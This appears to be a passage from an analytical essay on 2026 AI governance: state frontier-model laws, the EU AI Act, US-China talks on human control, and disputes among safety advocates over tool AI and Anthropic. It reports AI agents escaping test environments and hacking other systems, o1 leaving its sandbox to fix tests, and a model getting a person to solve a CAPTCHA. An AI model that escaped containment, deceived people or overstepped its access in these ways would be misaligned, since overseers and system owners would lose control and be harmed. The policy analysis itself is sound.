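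### Whether any of these laws could stop a model

One New York provision resembles a licence. From January, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar rule. The New York statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so officials could learn from it who was building a superintelligence, but it wouldn't give them grounds to refuse permission.

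The duty to follow a published framework could have more effect. New York's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own framework. If a company's framework promised to stop training at some level of danger, the state could punish it for carrying on. That would attach a modest legal penalty to the kind of voluntary commitment Sanders and Casar want to enforce. But the company could rewrite the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

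The fines are small. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. A first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the full requirements, and it would be negligible to a company that expected superintelligence to earn it trillions.

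Legislators in two of these states had voted for stricter rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In an analysis, the California State Assembly calls the bill's successor, SB 53, "much narrower" and "very light-touch", and says it relies on transparency to keep developers accountable.

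New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the legislature finished passing them on 11 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The replacement text omits that prohibition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) had noted that the changes would largely align the law with California's.

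Both lost provisions fell far short of a tool-only policy. They concerned the harm a model might do, whether or not it was autonomous or generally intelligent, and would have let a developer release an AGI if the risk was reasonable. But a regulator who thought nobody could control such a system could have used them against its release. Majorities in both legislatures were willing to allow this, but their governors were not.

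The European Union has kept a stronger power over general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must then test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. If the Commission still finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026).

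Of these laws, the AI Act comes closest to letting officials stop a model for being too capable, if its capabilities made the risk unacceptable. The Commission would have to make the case against that particular model, and it could keep the model off the European market but could not stop an American company from building it. That limit matters much more for superintelligence than for an unsafe chatbot, because a superintelligent system that escaped in California could cause harm in Europe without being sold there.

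The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters described on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations may test the limits of the Commission's powers, because some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research before release protects such tests. If they are right, the law covers a model once it is on sale but not during much of the period when a developer might first lose control of it.

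The US government has no comparable standing power. According to Crowell & Moring, an executive order from the Trump administration creates a voluntary regime for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training computation brings a model under it. The Commerce Department's shutdown of two Anthropic models shows that officials will stop a model they consider too dangerous, even under a president who opposes robust regulation. But it gives other developers little idea of when officials might do so again.

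### Oversight, off-switches and self-improvement

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems use language familiar to supporters of tool AI. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to override its decisions or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

Those rules depend on what people use a system for. They apply to AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university, and to some products such as medical devices. Even a fairly simple program that ranks job applicants needs a stop button. The rules don't require one for a frontier model just because it is very capable, but if a company used that model to rank applicants, the hiring system would have to comply.

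European legislators wanted a person to be able to correct a machine's unfair decisions, and a recruiter can do that as long as the machine follows instructions. A stop button addresses that concern well, but it may not work on the kind of machine Aguirre worries about, one that could prevent anyone from correcting it.

The EU's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of people, since 2 December 2026. This is weak evidence that legislators would accept a ban on superintelligence. A regulator can recognise a nudification app by what it does, and hardly anyone will defend it, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to cover a system that doesn't exist yet and that its developers expect to cure diseases.

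None of the four laws limits AI that improves itself, which the Pro-Human AI Declaration would prohibit AI from doing autonomously. The state laws come closest, because they require large developers to manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and that would include an AI that runs the developer's own research. The developer would have to assess the danger and send the state a summary, but it could then let the research continue without an engineer approving anything.

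The state laws also barely address governments. New York and Illinois exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A federal project to build AGI, like the one a congressional commission recommended in 2024, could therefore fall largely outside those definitions. Campaigners who fear that AGI would concentrate power in a government would need a federal law or a treaty to prevent that.

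### "Human control" in the US-China talks

China's leaders have endorsed the campaigners' basic principle more often than American leaders have. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, he told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). That title comes from China's account of their talks.

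At the September summit, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

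The U.S.-China talks cover all AI, not just superintelligence in the campaigners' sense, and neither government has announced that it wants a ban. The White House's name for them, the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", is misleading because it uses Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' versions of the agreement, and China's calls the talks an AI dialogue.

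On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well together, "ensuring that its development remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He also wanted them to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide.

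These statements are better evidence for Tegmark's view of China than Elon Musk's second-hand story about talking to Chinese officials, because they are public and Xi has repeated them. They suggest that China would at least discuss a treaty. But Tegmark's argument also depends on Chinese leaders believing that nobody can control a superintelligence, which Wang did not claim. A government that expects its engineers to be able to control a superintelligence can sincerely promise human control while continuing to build one.

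The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken for the American side, expected the United States and China to swap methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That is a modest version of the inspections and standards Ro Khanna asked for, because governments can swap testing methods without letting anyone into their data centres.

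If runaway agents from one country attacked computers in the other, the first country's government could use the incident channel to explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Like the Kill Switch Act, though, the channel would help only after a developer had lost control.

Bessent announced something closer to a prohibition after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that a human should always be involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. A nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action, so the pledge overlaps with the declaration's demand to prohibit AI that can control weapons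 of mass destruction.

The pledge is vague, since "involved" could describe a general who makes the decision or a junior officer who clicks through hundreds of targets in an hour. Bessent mentioned no way for either country to check that the other was complying, and neither government seems to have published a joint text. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Only the American side has therefore described the pledge, though short official summaries leave out many things, so the omission doesn't show that China disagrees.

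Still, an agreement on weapons could be the easiest place to start. Most Americans want a treaty against autonomous weapons, and generals also have reasons to want a human in charge. An agreement on research laboratories would be much harder to reach, because companies racing to build AGI have a commercial reason to remove humans from the work.

The two governments were competing hard while they talked. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese groups rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists export controls among the issues negotiators must settle for the talks to succeed.

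Brookings also draws a warning from the last attempt at talks, in Geneva in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met to discuss military uses of AI. The Americans sent technical experts, and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. A treaty restricting training runs would need both kinds of people on both sides. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

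### Declarations without obligations

The broadest international statement on AI in 2026, the declaration from February's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, does not mention human control or superintelligence (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Ninety countries endorsed it, including the United States and China, as did the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration covers access to computing, skills, energy use and scientific cooperation, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its section on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". The White House prefers a similar approach, which is far from what any of the campaigners want.

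The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, deals more with dangerous models. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

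Comparing the two documents gives a rough idea of how governments might receive an international ban. Both leading AI powers supported the New Delhi declaration, which placed almost no demands on them, but neither supported the Paris Call, which was slightly more demanding. A treaty against superintelligence would be far more demanding than either. However, each government might accept limits if the other did too, and neither document included such mutual limits.

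On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He called for international standards but left their content open, so they could include a ban or a system of tests. Britain's Andy Burnham, who put human control first among his principles for the G20, is asking for something similar. Guterres can't require any government to take part, so his deadline will matter only if some large countries adopt it.

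### What campaigners can take credit for

Advocacy groups had a part in California's law. The official bill analysis, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists the bill's sources as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In California, a bill's source is usually the group that proposed it or asked a legislator to carry it. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, wrote a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute in 2023.

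Newsom also contributed to SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, he convened a group of experts, and the California State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement their report's recommendations. The advocates kept the subject under discussion, and the experts shaped what could pass. New York and Illinois then used much of California's text, so a few groups in California indirectly influenced the rules for developers almost everywhere.

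Little of this can be credited to the programme for tool AI. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Newsom signed California's SB 53 three weeks before the Statement on Superintelligence came out. Aguirre had published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025, but neither law includes the strict liability, licensing or caps on computation he proposed. Of the three states' legislatures, only Illinois's first passed its law after the campaign for prohibition had become well known. That law added audits, which Aguirre also wants, but not a prohibition.

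In Europe, the Future of Life Institute has a better claim to have influenced the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, since it lobbied for the Act to cover them. Many other groups did too, and the main evidence of the institute's influence is its own account. By contrast, the Commission proposed the Act's requirement for human oversight in 2021, more than three years before Tegmark's essay on tool AI, as part of a law about safety and fundamental rights.

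It is also unclear how much campaigners influenced the talks with China. Trump and Xi had agreed to them by mid-May 2026, four months before Sanders called for a treaty at the Pro-Human Assembly. The summer's accidents and the industry's warnings probably did more than the assembly to put AI high on the agenda in September, because officials in both countries could see that agents had already escaped. Campaigners may have made it easier for Trump to discuss safety with Xi without looking weak to supporters such as Bannon, but nobody involved in the talks has said so publicly.

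## Disagreement among AI safety advocates

Some of the most persistent critics of the tool-AI programme agree with its supporters that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Many of them doubt that a ban is worth asking for, and some work for the companies it would restrict. Others think the programme is too lenient.

### Tegmark's two camps

In an October 2025 LessWrong post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark asked people who worry about AI to choose between two camps (Tegmark, 2025). Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely, and Camp B doesn't want to race at all. People in Camp A typically think that capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so they would rather have their own company or country build it first. People in Camp B expect the race to end in extinction, tyranny or a machine nobody can control.

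Tegmark thinks the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction hid this split, because Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman signed it along with their critics. The Statement on Superintelligence exposed the split, because he invited the chief executive of every US frontier company to sign and none did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI as signers, but none of those companies' leaders. Among the eight developers it covers, only the chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese company, signed.

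Some readers welcomed the division. One commenter thought the label "AI safety" had grouped people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, with people who don't, and that pretending they were allies made it harder to stop the second group. Another objected to calling Camp A's position nuanced, and compared it to the work of statisticians who denied that smoking causes cancer.

Critics mostly accepted that the disagreement was real, but several disliked Tegmark's title, which they thought encouraged readers to treat a policy question as a matter of identity. One person who fit neither camp wanted a serious attempt at global coordination, safety research in case that failed, and no unilateral halt by a relatively responsible developer. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply post, called Tegmark's framing counterproductive and offered a choice between two plans instead.

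The commenter who fitted neither camp has the stronger argument, because Tegmark's division leaves out people who want everyone to stop but think that one company stopping alone would do no good. Tegmark also wrote that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments while Camp B wants binding standards. That fairly described much of the industry in 2025, but Amodei now wants binding standards and still rejects a halt, so support for regulation no longer shows which camp someone is in.

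### Whether tools would stay tools

Four objections come up repeatedly when people who fear AI argue about allowing only tool AI. The most technical comes from the independent writer Gwern Branwen. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that incentives favor agents. A system works more slowly if a person has to approve and carry out every action, so customers will pay more for one that acts by itself. Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what data to collect, how long to work on a problem and which software to use will learn more than one that only answers the question it is given.

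The economic half of this prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies are building agents because their users want them. It also gives early examples of models taking initiative. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model found a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went much further.

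The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. AlphaFold became better than any biologist at predicting protein structures without acting on the world, so AI can be superhuman at some tasks without agency. But predicting a structure is a well-defined problem with a lot of existing data. Gwern's argument applies more strongly to the AI scientists that Amodei hopes will cure diseases, because they would have to decide which experiment to do next.

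Tegmark has a good reply to the economic part of Gwern's argument. Gwern describes what companies will build if no law stops them, which is a reason to pass one. Tegmark expects that under binding safety standards, companies would compete for profit by building powerful tools they can control, much as drug companies compete to develop medicines that will pass clinical trials.

Such a law would, however, have to counter customers' constant temptation to turn passive models into agents, as they could with Bengio's Scientist AI. Aguirre's scheme would allow many of these home-made agents, because it does not ban systems for autonomy alone. Regulators could therefore ignore most of them until the models that people can run without supervision become capable enough to be dangerous.

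### The political cost of asking for a ban

A second group of critics worries that a ban cannot pass and that demanding one will make all supporters of AI regulation look extreme. Voters prefer mandatory standards to a ban when a pollster offers both, and even the Alliance for Secure AI wants something more measured than the Sanders-Casar bill.

An OpenAI employee who replied to Tegmark's post declined to sign the Statement on Superintelligence for a related reason. The employee wrote that there is no agreement on what superintelligence is or how working on it differs from working on AI in general, so laws based on the statement would turn out badly. The employee also considered openness essential to safety and expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy.

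Another commenter liked the demand for scientific consensus but not the demand for public support. This person had lived in California for decades and distrusted decisions by referendum, citing Brexit as a warning. The commenter argued that people instinctively dislike free speech, immigration and free markets, and have them only because elites took a stand. The commenter accepted that the statement doesn't require a referendum but, despite having signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one because it requires public "buy-in".

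Tegmark would settle the definitions once the political will exists. A supporter added that restraint can begin without a law, citing the moratorium on recombinant DNA research associated with the 1975 Asilomar conference. That precedent is encouraging for scientists who agree with each other but less helpful for AI, where companies have already spent enormous sums and their leaders have openly refused to stop.

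There is little sign so far that ban campaigns use up advocates' credibility, though the claim is plausible. ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI disagree about prohibition, but all three supported the AI Kill Switch Act, which has a Republican co-sponsor and wouldn't ban anything. Some legislators may have stayed away from the bill because of the groups backing it, but nobody seems to have asked them.

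### Whether the careful should stop first

Many safety researchers accept that the race is dangerous but fear that if a responsible developer dropped out, a careless one would take the lead. The Future of Life Institute's own ratings give this some support, since the industry's average score would fall if Anthropic closed. Anthropic scored highest in the institute's summer 2026 index, with 2.66 (a C+), while xAI scored 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

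Whether it matters which developer builds superintelligence first depends on how hard superintelligence is to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks great to anyone who believes its methods can solve the problem, and that things look grim for everyone if they can't. On the second view, a developer with a C+ and one with an F would both lose control, so it would hardly matter which got there first.

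In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (November 2026), Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks anyone who chooses to build it must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

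By that standard, Soares finds Amodei evasive. In September the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei brought up the recent resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. In his legislative plan, which came out 11 days after Soares's essay, Amodei makes a more serious attempt to change the circumstances, though Soares would presumably ask why Amodei calls a halt undesirable.

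Campaigners also have a simpler answer, which is that a law would stop every American developer at once. That would still leave the problem of Chinese developers. The signature of Z.ai's chief executive slightly helps the campaigners' case there, but Z.ai continued to develop AI, since the Future of Life Institute was still rating it as an AI developer the following summer.

### The cost of never building it

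The fourth objection is that people would lose too much by giving up superintelligence permanently. Neither Tegmark nor Aguirre proposes that, although Tegmark's post acknowledges that people dispute whether a superintelligence could ever meet his safety standards. The objection applies much better to the Sanders-Casar and ControlAI bills, whose bans are permanent.

Advocates' views of a ban also depend on whose interests they count. Longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, would mind a fifty-year delay very little if it made extinction less likely, but would object to a permanent ban because it could forfeit most of what the future might hold. Advocates who care mainly about people alive today will worry about a ban of any length, because patients who need a cure this decade won't benefit from one in 2080. A conditional prohibition addresses the longtermist objection fairly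 well but does hardly anything for people alive today.

A conditional ban also risks becoming permanent. If Dean Ball is right that researchers must build much of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, a strict ban would prevent anyone from meeting its conditions. Campaigners could reduce that risk by specifying what research would remain legal, which the Statement on Superintelligence does not do.

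### The complaint that tool AI allows too much

Some people who fear AI worry about its military use even when it stays under human control. Tegmark's post offers tools to governments that "aspire for dominance (economic and military)", and a weapon that obeys its owner perfectly would count as a tool. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers treated the industry's turn to military work as an emerging harm. They noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses and then reversed course between 2024 and 2026. A tool-only law that addressed only loss of control would not restrict this work.

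Tegmark compares his safety standards to those of the Food and Drug Administration. One of his commenters thought he should instead imitate the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Tegmark's proposal is already closer to nuclear inspection than the comparison with medicines suggests, because his standards would apply during development as well as at release.

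MIRI questions whether developers can make the tools that campaigners promise. The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that engineers can't make AIs "come out as docile tools just because they wish it so". On this view, models tend to become more driven and behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, even if nobody decides to build an agent.

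The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute both oppose building superintelligence, but they disagree about tools. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wants to go "full steam ahead" with them, whereas MIRI's argument implies that a tool may stop being one as developers make it more capable. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligence would be fatal whoever built it. If that is right, no country or company can safely be an exception, and only a worldwide halt would be enough. MIRI has nevertheless welcomed smaller steps, including the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill.

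PauseAI and the institute disagree mainly about where to set the limit. If a company wanted to train a passive model with ten times the computation of GPT-4 to advise doctors, Aguirre would let it apply for a licence, because the model is well under his initial cap. PauseAI would make the company wait, because the model would almost certainly be more powerful than GPT-4 and nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely. MIRI's argument would also count against the model, since training might give it goals that nobody intended.

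PauseAI's line is easier to justify to people who think tools can turn into agents, because it doesn't rely on regulators noticing when that happens. But it makes the campaigners' promise of continued medical progress harder to keep, because every general model more capable than one from 2023 would have to wait. The Future of Life Institute was closer to PauseAI in 2024, when it supported a pause on frontier experiments, and leaders of all three organisations still sign many of the same statements.

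### The break with Anthropic

AI safety advocates signed a joint statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised it, and more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter.

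The signers include Tegmark, Aguirre, Soares and the heads of PauseAI and ControlAI. They also include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Joe Allen, who helped start Humans First. The most surprising signer is Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc, the best-known accelerationist movement, under the name "Beff Jezos". In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, as saying the signers "disagree on almost everything".

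Verdon and Tegmark can both support the statement because it condemns Anthropic for lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which Verdon can take as an objection to regulation and Tegmark as an objection to weak regulation. It includes no proposal for a law, so a signature shows distrust of Anthropic but doesn't indicate whether the signer thinks AGI should be legal.

The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), challenges the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. Constantin sets out three charges:

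- **Self-improvement.** Anthropic warns about AI that builds better AI, but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- **Broken promises.** In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, and dropped its commitments to pause on its own.
- **Lobbying.** It worked to weaken AI safety bills.

The second charge is the most damaging to the hope that voluntary commitments could replace a ban. Anthropic had promised to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it withdrew that promise as the technology became more dangerous. It could reply that pausing alone would have achieved little. That may be true, but it was equally true when the company made the promise.

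The evidence on lobbying is less clear. Mowshowitz examined a leaked draft bill from Anthropic in October and judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't convinced it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. His assessment supports the complaint that Anthropic's proposals could leave the public with less protection, but it doesn't show that the company acted out of self-interest. Amodei's November plan would leave the states much more freedom.

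The Future of Life Institute's safety index ranked Anthropic first in July. Four months later, the institute's chair and chief executive signed a statement calling the company unsafe. The two judgments are compatible, since Anthropic ranked first with only a C+. Singling out the highest-ranked company still looks odd, though the statement's preamble gives a reason: no rival uses a reputation for safety to its advantage in the same way. A reader who saw only the statement might conclude that other companies were safer, which the institute's own scores contradict.

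Anthropic rejects the criticism. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says the company wants "a race to the top on safety", in which it pushes competitors to be careful by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. Three weeks before that statement, Mowshowitz had taken a position between Anthropic and its critics, writing that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

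Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was much harsher, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI, and Coxon spoke to them. None of this visibly hurt the sale, which raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised by going public.

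The quarrel is personal because the two sides used to be one community. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, and Nolan reports that most of their early colleagues came from the AI safety movement. Many were effective altruists. The person who reposted Tegmark's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded "with dismay" that most of effective altruism's money and influence was on Camp A's side, and had stopped identifying as an effective altruist. The post gives no figures, and Open Philanthropy's early support for the project that became Humans First suggests that not all of the money has gone to Camp A.

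Some AI safety advocates still go to work for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith announced a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and discussed at length whether people worried about safety should work at such companies. One defence is that improving the systems companies will build anyway is more achievable than stopping the companies from building them. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* thought this argument too convenient coming from Anthropic's staff, because the commenter believed the company's founder had helped start the AI race.

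Outsiders still want these employees' support. Tegmark wrote that someone at a leading company would have signed the Statement on Superintelligence but feared the effect on their career, and he offered to collect promises from people to sign if five or ten colleagues did too. The OpenAI employee who opposed the statement encouraged co-workers who agreed with it to sign, and did not believe the company would punish them. Another commenter saw a different obstacle in the institute's announcement email, which had urged people to "take our future back from Big Tech", an awkward slogan to send to undecided people who work at those companies.
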